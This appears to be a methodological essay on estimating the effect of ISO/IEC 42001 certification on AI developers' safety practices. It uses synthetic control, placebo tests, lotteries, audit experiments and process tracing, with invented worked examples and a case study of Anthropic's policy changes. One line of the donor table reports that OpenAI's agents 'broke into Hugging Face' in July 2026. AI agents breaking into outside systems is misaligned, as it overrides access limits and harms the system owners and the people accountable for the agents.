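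An invented case shows the result. The adopter and donor A have safety-minded leaders, and donor B does not. Public alarm about AI rises and falls, and it moves scores only at companies with such leaders. The right synthetic control is therefore donor A alone. Write L for the average squared effect of alarm before adoption, and s for the variance of each company's random error. In a very long record, the weight that gives the closest match is:

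weight on donor A = (L + s) / (L + 2s)

If L equals s, donor A gets a weight of two-thirds, and more rounds only bring the weight closer to that wrong value. If alarm then adds 9 points at companies with safety-minded leaders, the synthetic control gains only 6 of those points, and the estimated effect is 3 points too high. If s is a tenth of L, the weight is 11/12 and the bias is 0.75 points. Precise scores therefore matter as much as a long record.

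The errors do not average out when alarm drives safety-minded companies to seek certification, because alarm is then not equally likely to rise or fall after adoption.

Ferman and Pinto partly address this by subtracting each company's average earlier score before choosing weights. Permanent differences in level then don't bias the estimate, and under some conditions it is both less biased and less variable than difference-in-differences. However, adoption must still be unrelated to temporary influences, such as a wave of alarm, that affect some companies more than others. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Improve the Synthetic Control Method* (2023) adds that subtracting an average of only a few rounds introduces another bias, which shrinks as the number of rounds increases.

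*On the Properties of the Synthetic Control Estimator* (2019) finds that the method can be reliable despite an imperfect match when there are many donors and many periods, but there are too few frontier developers for that result to help.

*A Method of Moments Approach to Asymptotically Unbiased Synthetic Controls* (Fry, 2023) sets some companies aside and uses them as instruments. It then weights the remaining donors so that the gap between the adopter and its synthetic control is uncorrelated with the scores of the companies set aside. In the invented case, a third company with safety-minded leaders would expose the problem, because its score would rise and fall with the gap.

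A company used in this way only has to be untreated before the adopter's start date, so one that certified later, such as Microsoft, could be used. The method still needs a long record and random errors that are unrelated across companies. It also splits an already small group of companies in two.

### What newer versions repair

*Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (Spruk, 2026) reviews several newer versions of the method, including augmented synthetic control, which adds a statistical model to correct for any remaining mismatch. For the adopter that scored above every donor, the gap just before certification was 16 points. If the model predicts that a lead keeps 90 per cent of its size, the correction is 14.4 points and the estimated effect is 5.6. If it predicts that leads grow by 10 per cent, the estimated effect is 2.4. The model would have to be fitted to donors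 that never scored above 66 and applied to a company that scored 80, so the correction is reliable only if the same pattern holds at higher scores.

Synthetic difference-in-differences weights the earlier rounds as well as the donors. It gives more weight to the rounds that best predict the donors' later scores, which reduces bias from hidden influences that change over time. If all the weight fell on the last round before certification, the estimated effect would be 20 − 16 = 4. The method assumes that the rounds chosen using the donors are also a suitable baseline for the adopter. This is doubtful for certification, because the last round is often the best predictor for the donors but is also the round in which the adopter is most likely to have been preparing for its audit.

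Another version handles staggered adoption by choosing weights for several companies that adopt at different dates, so that the match is close both for each adopter and for their average. Averaging helps if some adopters score above their synthetic controls and others below, but if they all score above every donor, the errors point the same way and do not cancel out. The method also needs donors that remain uncertified while the effects appear.

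### Placebo tests with few donors

Lei and Sudijono (2025), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, reviewed 31 applications of synthetic control and found that small samples were very common. The method's first application, which estimated how terrorism affected the economy of Spain's Basque Country, compared 17 regions, and the German study compared 17 countries. The smallest possible p-value in each study was 1/17, so neither could reach the 5 per cent level.

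Lei and Sudijono propose a test that leaves out two units at a time instead of one. The number of reference estimates then grows with the square of the number of units, which allows finer p-values. For California, the p-value is 0.024 with the new test and 0.026 with the ordinary one. In simulations with 30 states, the new test's false positive rate was below the intended rate. Its proven guarantee is weaker, since with ten companies and a 5 per cent test, the false positive rate is only guaranteed to be at most 10 per cent.

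Both tests treat every unit as equally likely to adopt. Lei and Sudijono find that California's result might no longer be significant at the 5 per cent level if states' chances of adopting differed from equal chances by a factor of about 1.4. Developers' chances of seeking a certificate probably differ by much more than that.

A poor match can also put the adopter at the top of the ranking when certification had no effect. In the example where the adopter is above every donor, average companies would have close synthetic controls and small gaps, so the adopter's gap of 20 would probably rank first regardless. A better guide is the ratio used for California, which divides the mean squared gap after adoption by the mean squared gap before it. Here the ratio is 400 divided by 175, or only 2.3.

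### How far a trend can bend

Confidence intervals for synthetic control are often too narrow because researchers estimate the error after a company adopts a standard from the gaps between the company and its synthetic control before adoption. They choose the weights to make those earlier gaps small, so the gaps can understate the later error.

Spruk simulated a case with 14 donors, 11 periods before adoption and an adopter outside the donors' range. Conventional 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect only 82 per cent of the time, even though Spruk calculated them using the true rate at which the adopter drifted away from its synthetic control, which a researcher would not know. Intervals that allowed for no drift contained the true effect 29 per cent of the time.

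Spruk divides the record before the adoption date into two parts, fits the weights on the first, measures the gap in the second and extends that gap's trend past the adoption date. In the same simulation, the resulting intervals contained the true effect 95 per cent of the time, but they were roughly nine times as wide as the conventional intervals that allowed for no drift. When random errors persisted strongly from one period to the next, Spruk's intervals contained the true effect only 77 per cent of the time.

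Extending a straight line assumes that the gap would have kept growing at the same rate without treatment, which might not be true. Spruk therefore calculates a breakdown curvature, the smallest bend in the line that would make an effect of zero compatible with the data. For the adopter above every donor, the gap grew by 3 points a round before certification and by 4 points a round afterwards. Ignoring random error, the estimated effect disappears if the gap's growth could have risen by one point a round without certification.

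Researchers can then check how much the gaps curved for donors that adopted no standard. If many curved by more than the breakdown curvature, the result is fragile. Spruk applied this to the three best-known synthetic control studies.

| Study and outcome | Breakdown curvature (yearly change in the gap's annual growth) | Donors whose gaps bent more |
|---|---|---|
| German reunification, GDP per person | $72.5 | 0 of 16 |
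| German reunification, leaving out 1990 | $33.8 | 1 of 16 |
| Basque terrorism, GDP per person | $3.3 | 6 of 16 |
| California, cigarette packets per person | 0.017 | 34 of 38 |

The German result is the strongest, although it partly depends on treating 1990 as a normal year. The monetary union between East and West Germany that July, three months before reunification, may already have affected West German output. The Basque result is in between, but it looks stronger when the weights have to match the level of GDP as well as its movements, because no donor's gap then changed enough to overturn it.

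The California study, which textbooks use to teach the method, is the most fragile of the three. With a straight trend, Spruk estimates a fall of 8.1 packets per person, with an interval from 1.0 to 15.1. If the trend bends very slightly, the interval includes zero. This does not show that the tobacco programme failed. Spruk used only the sales figures, without the original study's other predictors, and chose the weights using only data from the 1970s. The curvatures of the donors' gaps are also rough estimates. But if a state with 19 years of earlier data and 38 donors gives such a fragile result, a study of one AI developer is unlikely to do better.

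### Choices that can produce a result

The invented scores for one adopter and one donor have so far produced estimated effects of 20, 7, 5.6, 4, 2.4 and 1. A researcher who wanted certification to look effective, or useless, could plausibly justify several of these estimates.

An evaluator could also change the estimate by choosing different donors. Excluding the best donor on the grounds that it might be preparing for its own audit would lower the synthetic control and raise the raw estimate above 20. The period used to set the weights also matters. Spruk's interval for California excludes zero when the weights come from the first half of the earlier record, but runs from a fall of 14.2 packets to a rise of 14.0 when they come from the first two-thirds.

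Researchers can also often reach a statistically significant result by trying different sets of predictors, as simulations by Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2020), cited by Fry, show. The choice of predictors matters less when the record before the standard is long and the researcher matches many of the outcomes in it, but a short record doesn't offer this protection.

Synthetic control has a safeguard that regression lacks, because its weights depend only on data from before adoption. Abadie points out that researchers can therefore publish the weights before anyone has seen the later outcomes. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences*, Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues (2026) had experts judge synthetic control studies with 16 questions in four groups. The same groups can organise a list of what an evaluator of an AI standard should fix in advance.

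| Group | Decisions to fix |
|---|---|
| Context and design | The start date, the rounds to leave out because of audit preparation, and the donors, with a reason for each exclusion |
| Data | The practices to score, the documents that count as evidence, and how to treat missing evidence |
| Estimation and inference | The predictors and their importance, the rounds for fitting and for checking the weights, whether to match levels or changes, and the placebo statistic |
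| Checks | A backdated start, the removal of each donor in turn, and the amount of bending that would be plausible |

Publishing the synthetic control weights now would be a weak safeguard for certificates issued in 2024 and 2025, because evaluators already know a good deal about how the certified companies behaved afterwards. It would work much better for a developer that announces today that it will seek certification next year.

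### A design for one certified developer

Anthropic is probably the best candidate for a synthetic control study because it has a dated certificate and its announcement refers to its whole management system. The baseline would end in December 2023, and the period after adoption would begin in January 2025.

A donor cannot be used as a comparison from the date when either it or Anthropic, but not both, makes a commitment during the study. The same applies if a large shock hits only the donor, or if the donor agrees to outside audits.

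| Possible donor | Usable for this study? |
|---|---|
| Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce | No: they hold certificates themselves |
| Google | Until September 2026, when it signed the White House accord that leads to outside audits |
| OpenAI | Until July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Meta | Until July 2025, when it refused to sign the EU code that Anthropic signed |
| DeepSeek | Doubtful: it made similar promises in China in December 2024 |
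| Mistral, xAI | Doubtful: they did not sign the 2023 White House commitments, which Anthropic did |

The evaluator would also have to confirm that none of the last six held a certificate. Even then, only Google and OpenAI would be sound donors for more than a few months, and a placebo test with two donors cannot give a p-value below one-third. Adding the three doubtful companies would lower that minimum to one-sixth but worsen the comparison.

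The baseline data are just as limited, with only one published round of scores, from October 2023. An evaluator could score archived company websites for each quarter of 2022 and 2023, which would give eight observations each for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but far fewer for DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which were founded in 2023. Spruk intends the divided-record method for about a dozen earlier periods and a dozen donors, and the method needs at least four periods in the second part to give a useful interval. Eight quarters would leave four for choosing the weights and four for checking them.

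Scoring the websites monthly would not help much, because scores persist from one month to the next. In one of Spruk's designs, allowing for moderate persistence increased the margin for random error by about 50%.

This design could not credibly estimate the size of the effect of Anthropic's certificate. It could reveal a sudden, large change in something outsiders can check, such as how long independent testers had a model before its release, if nothing similar happened at Google or OpenAI. A gradual improvement of a few points would be impossible to distinguish from the trend. Even a sudden change would need other evidence to support it, because testing the result by removing either donor, Google or OpenAI, would leave only one company to compare with Anthropic.

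## Other evidence when companies are too few

When comparable developers are too few, evaluators can compare other units, such as the products of a single company or the hundreds of certified firms that do not train frontier models. They could also build a lottery into future audits, or search one company's records for the reasons it changed a practice. None of these approaches estimates the average effect of certification on frontier developers, but evaluators can use each to answer a narrower question.

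### Products inside and outside a certificate

When a certificate covers only named products, as at AWS and IBM, the company's other products can serve as the comparison group. Suppose AWS sells some AI services outside its certification scope, and an evaluator knows how long AWS took to fix reported security flaws in each service. The evaluator could then compare fix times for the certified services with those for the others.

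| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified services | 40 days | 25 days | −15 |
| Uncertified services | 45 days | 38 days | −7 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −15 − (−7) = −8, or repairs that are eight days faster. These services share senior managers and face the same laws, so the effects of both largely cancel out, unlike in a comparison of AWS with Google. The estimate still assumes parallel trends, and that assumption would fail if AWS had certified the services whose customers were already pressing for faster repairs.

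Shared staff and policies can bias the comparison. If one security team handles flaws in every service and learned a better routine while preparing for the audit, the uncertified services improve too. Suppose this accounts for five days of their seven-day improvement. The certificate then made repairs 13 days faster at the certified services, so the estimate of eight days is too small. The estimate would be too large if AWS had moved engineers from uncertified services to certified ones. At best, the comparison identifies the extra effect of being inside the certificate's scope, because anything top management changes across the whole company cancels out.

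Some practices cannot differ between a company's products. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials of its commercial products and deals with its consumer products on a separate page. Even if the certificate covered only the commercial products, both kinds run on the same Claude models, so testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release would apply to both.

The data are also hard to get for cloud services, because a provider can often fix a flaw without telling anyone. An evaluator would need the company's internal records, or dates from the outsiders who reported the flaws.

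IBM's Granite models are easier to study because anyone can download them. As long as old versions remain available, a researcher can create a baseline that nobody recorded at the time by running the same safety tests on models released before and after certification. Open IBM models outside the scope of the certification could serve as the comparison. The researcher could also count the safety results that IBM published with each release, but would need to choose carefully which practices to measure. Gauthier and Leist describe IBM's testing of Granite against real-world threats and its digital signatures on the models as going beyond what certification requires, so the standard might not explain a difference in those practices.

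### The many certified software vendors

There are enough certified software vendors for ordinary statistics. Typeform (2026), whose product turns online forms into workflows, announced its certificate in June 2026. *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025) announced one for a company that sells software for running large organisations. Anaplan, another vendor, names Snowflake and KPMG Australia as certified too. An evaluator can use these announcements to date each company's adoption at least approximately.

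Suppose an evaluator compares 150 certified vendors with 150 similar uncertified ones, and score changes have a spread of 10 points in each group, as in the earlier panel of ten invented companies. The standard error is:

10 × √(1/150 + 1/150) ≈ 1.2 points

The study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 3.2 points, compared with 22 points when three of ten companies adopt the standard.

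The practice score would have to suit companies that mostly use other developers' models. It could record whether a vendor tests its AI features before launch, tells customers which models it relies on and lets them switch the features off. Archived websites would supply some of this information. Vendors' answers to the security questionnaires that corporate customers send them might be a better source, because customers often ask the same questions every year. However, vendors have a reason to answer favourably.

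A large sample does not remove self-selection. Anaplan argues that early certification sets a vendor apart because few have it, which suggests that vendors that want to win cautious customers adopt first. Those vendors might have improved fastest even without a certificate.

The result might carry over to the parts of a frontier developer that resemble a software vendor, such as the teams that handle customer data or respond to complaints, but not to decisions that vendors never face. An evaluator could compare certification's effect on vendors that train their own small models with its effect on vendors that only buy access to someone else's. If the effect were smaller in the first group, it would be risky to assume that certification changes much at a frontier developer. Even if the effects were equal, the evaluator would be extrapolating from small models to the largest.

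### Adoption on paper only

A positive average effect among vendors could hide companies that write the required procedures and carry on as before. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022) looked for this in workplace safety. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* used a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, some of which had a certified safety management system. Each workplace was scored on five scales for systematic safety processes and seven for specific measures to prevent harm.

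Certified workplaces scored higher on average on both kinds of scale, so they had not generally adopted the standard only on paper. But a small group made considerably less effort than uncertified workplaces. Another small group scored high on process and low on content, which Madsen and colleagues regard as a possible sign of window dressing. The survey was carried out only once, so it cannot establish that certification raised effort. Workplaces also rated themselves, and those that treat certification as a formality may also treat the questionnaire as one.

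Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 to study when American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed themselves without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to do so. If the same holds for AI, a voluntary standard may have the least effect on companies with the weakest safety practices.

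An evaluator of AI vendors could use the Danish distinction and score documents separately from actions. A written impact assessment would count as process, and delaying a launch because of the assessment would count as content. If certification raised only the process score, most of the improvement would be in the vendors' documents rather than their actions.

### A lottery for subsidies

Self-selection disappears only if something other than a company's own plans determines whether it adopts a voluntary standard. Researchers can randomly choose which companies receive an offer that makes adoption more likely, although they cannot order companies to adopt the standard.

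Suppose a government offers free audits to a random half of 400 uncertified vendors. Of those with the offer, 40 per cent obtain a certificate, against 10 per cent of the rest, and practice scores end up 3 points higher on average in the first group (invented figures). The offer changed adoption for only 30 vendors in every 100, so the estimated effect of certification is:

3 / (0.40 − 0.10) = 10 points

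Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did the same division for Responsible Care, but used conditions at sister plants instead of a lottery. The estimate assumes that the offer changes vendors' conduct only through certification. That assumption would fail if the free audit came with a consultant who gave safety advice even to vendors that never finished the process.

This design makes the estimate less precise. With a spread of 10 points, the difference in scores between the two halves has a standard error of 1 point, but dividing by 0.30 to get the effect raises the standard error to 3.3 points. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more.

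The estimate also applies only to companies that adopt the standard because of the subsidy. A frontier developer that spends billions on computing is very unlikely to seek a certificate just because the audit is free. Even if the subsidy did persuade such companies, a two-sided permutation test with three of six receiving the offer could not give a p-value below 10 per cent.

### Auditors in Gujarat

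Researchers can also randomise how audits work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants likely to cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants normally choose and pay their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

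The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them by lottery for a reformed system, assigned each of these an auditor at random, and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeated ones.

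Under the ordinary system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment, repeated readings and bonuses as a package, so the effect of each change cannot be estimated separately from the lottery results.

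Companies also choose and pay their auditors under ISO/IEC 42001, so the false reports in Gujarat are a reasonable cause for concern. But a similar reform could be less effective for ISO/IEC 42001, because Gujarat's audits were compulsory and the regulator could close a plant. A second inspector could also remeasure the same chimney, whereas two honest auditors may disagree about whether an impact assessment is adequate.

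An accreditation body could adapt the design by sending a second auditor, without notice, to a random fifth of certified companies and comparing the two sets of findings. To learn whether such checks change companies' conduct, it would first have to choose at random which companies are subject to them. Even then, it would measure only the effect of stricter auditing on certified companies, not the effect of certification itself. Randomly assigning auditors would also require several to choose from, and Anthropic and IBM both used Schellman.

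### Inspections by lottery

Inspection dates can also be set at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in California that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that they had not. At the inspected workplaces, injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 18 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent (about 8 to 51 per cent).

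In a review under the same title, the US Department of Labor classes the study as non-experimental because the researchers did not know the full list from which the inspectors had drawn workplaces. They had to find comparison workplaces in the same industry and region and use difference-in-differences. The department still considers the evidence moderately strong because earlier injury trends were similar in both groups.

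The same three researchers later studied a federal programme with a complete record of its lottery. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 hazardous workplaces. Over about four years, selection for inspection led to 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to cause absence from work (p = 0.07). Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the selected workplaces, which implies a reduction of about 4 per cent (3 / 0.80) at those they visited.

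That figure doesn't account for the 24 per cent of unselected workplaces that inspectors also visited within three years. Subtracting them gives 3 / (0.80 − 0.24), or about 5 per cent, though this is rough because those visits usually came later. The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates the reduction at 9 per cent per inspection over five years. Even with a lottery, the estimated effect depends on the follow-up period and on how the analysis handles later inspections.

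Certification bodies could randomly choose the month of each company's surveillance audit. An evaluator with monthly data on, say, repair times could then compare companies that had just been audited with those still waiting. This would identify the short-term effect of an audit but miss any lasting effect, because every certified company is audited within about a year.

### Choosing who goes first

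With very few companies, a lottery may pick an adopter that no mixture of the others resembles. Doudchenko, Khosravi and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Design*, therefore propose choosing the adopters and the synthetic control weights together, using scores from before anyone adopts. For a single adopter, they aim to minimise:

expected squared error = (adopter's expected score − weighted average of the others' expected scores)² + noise variance × (1 + sum of squared weights)

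The first part penalises a poor match. The second penalises putting all the weight on one donor, whose random errors would then pass straight into the estimate.

Take three invented companies with steady scores of 40, 50 and 60 and a noise variance of 10.

| Company that adopts | Best synthetic control | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 40 | The company at 50 | 100 + 10 × 2 = 120 |
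| Score of 50 | Half of each of the other two | 0 + 10 × 1.5 = 15 |
| Score of 60 | The company at 50 | 100 + 10 × 2 = 120 |

The company with the middle score should adopt first, because a weighted average of the other two companies' scores can match it. In simulations with unemployment figures for American states, choosing the first adopter this way gave smaller errors and detected effects more often than randomised designs.

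If several developers were willing to seek certification, they could let researchers decide the order in this way. The researchers would need several rounds of earlier scores, and the donors would have to wait until any effect had time to appear. The researchers would also have to assume that the companies' scores would keep moving together, because the order would not be random and the estimate could be biased if one company changed course for other reasons. The estimate would apply to the chosen company, which would usually be a typical one under this design. Researchers would learn little about the company with the most advanced safety practices, which is often the one people most want to know about.

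### Tracing the reasons for a change

An evaluator with access to a single developer can investigate why it changed a particular practice. The evaluator lists rival explanations, works out what records each would have left, and looks for those records. Political scientists call this process tracing. It can identify the cause of one change in one company, but not an average effect. It depends on the surviving records being reasonably complete and on the evaluator's ability to judge how likely each record would be under each explanation.

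Suppose a developer begins to assess how people might misuse each new model.

| Record | Suggests the standard caused the change | Suggests the change was already planned |
|---|---|---|
| Dated policies | No draft mentions the practice before the decision to seek certification | An earlier draft describes it |
| Audit findings | An internal or Stage 1 audit lists it as missing | The auditor finds it already in use |
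| Corrective actions | Managers assign the work in response to the finding | The work continues an existing project |
| Budgets | The certification project pays for it | The safety team had already set money aside |
| Interviews | Engineers mention the audit without prompting | Engineers recall a plan from before the audit |
| Products | The practice starts only within the certification scope | It starts everywhere at once |

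Bayes' rule turns such a record into a probability. The odds of an explanation are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and a new record changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if the standard caused the change / chance of the record if it did not)

Say the evaluator begins with a 30 per cent probability that the standard caused the change, and then finds a Stage 1 report that lists the misuse assessment as missing. The evaluator judges that such a report would exist with a probability of 60 per cent if the standard was the cause, and 15 per cent if the company would have made the change anyway. The second figure is above zero because an auditor may list something that the company was about to do. The calculation is:

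(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.60 / 0.15) ≈ 1.71

Odds of 1.71 correspond to a probability of 63 per cent. The inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. An evaluator who judged the likelihoods to be 50 and 25 per cent would reach only 46 per cent. Finding that the safety team had budgeted for the assessment a year earlier could lower the probability to below the original 30 per cent.

Companies control most of these records, so an evaluator should agree with them on the list of documents before seeing any. Interviews are weaker evidence, since a compliance manager may exaggerate what certification achieved. Sometimes the expected record does not exist. For example, IBM's audit found no non-conformities, so if certification had changed anything at IBM by then, the evidence would be in records of how it prepared for the audit.

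### Anthropic's certificate and its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is unusually easy to trace because Anthropic publishes its past versions, with marked-up changes for recent ones. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 2.0 to 15 October 2024, three months before the company announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic was therefore probably revising the policy and preparing for the audit at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show whether the preparation prompted the revision or the revision came first. The announcement suggests that the revision came first, since Anthropic included the "recent update" of the policy in the existing work on which certification built.

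According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped this unilateral commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive partly blamed competition, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

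The certificate probably remained valid throughout. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) contains an ISO/IEC 42001 entry dated 21 October 2025, four months before the change, and the registry still displayed it about a year later. Anthropic still cited the certification as independent validation of its risk frameworks on a page updated on 23 July 2026, five months after the change. These pages do not rule out a suspension in between. The certificate's dates and the auditor's records could show whether one occurred. According to Schellman's *ISO Business Policy*, the firm's client directory gives the status of each certificate.

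If the certificate did stand, that is not evidence that Anthropic adopted the standard only on paper, because nothing in the standard required it to keep the promise. The certificate would almost certainly have stood whether the standard had greatly improved the company's routine risk management or changed nothing. If the likelihood is, say, 95 per cent under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evaluator's probability should not change. The certificate's survival also doesn't show whether Anthropic would have dropped the promise sooner without the certificate.

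The auditor may not have examined the new policy yet. If Anthropic's yearly surveillance audits fall near the January anniversary of its announcement, the first one after the policy change is due in early 2027.

Internal documents from the weeks before the decision would be more informative. An evaluator could use them to check whether staff assessed the risks of dropping the pause commitment, whether they used the procedure set up for ISO/IEC 42001, and whether the result altered the text. Version 3.0 also contains rules for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. If a draft showed that those rules came from an assessment under the ISO procedure, the standard would have had some effect on the revision that also removed the pause commitment.
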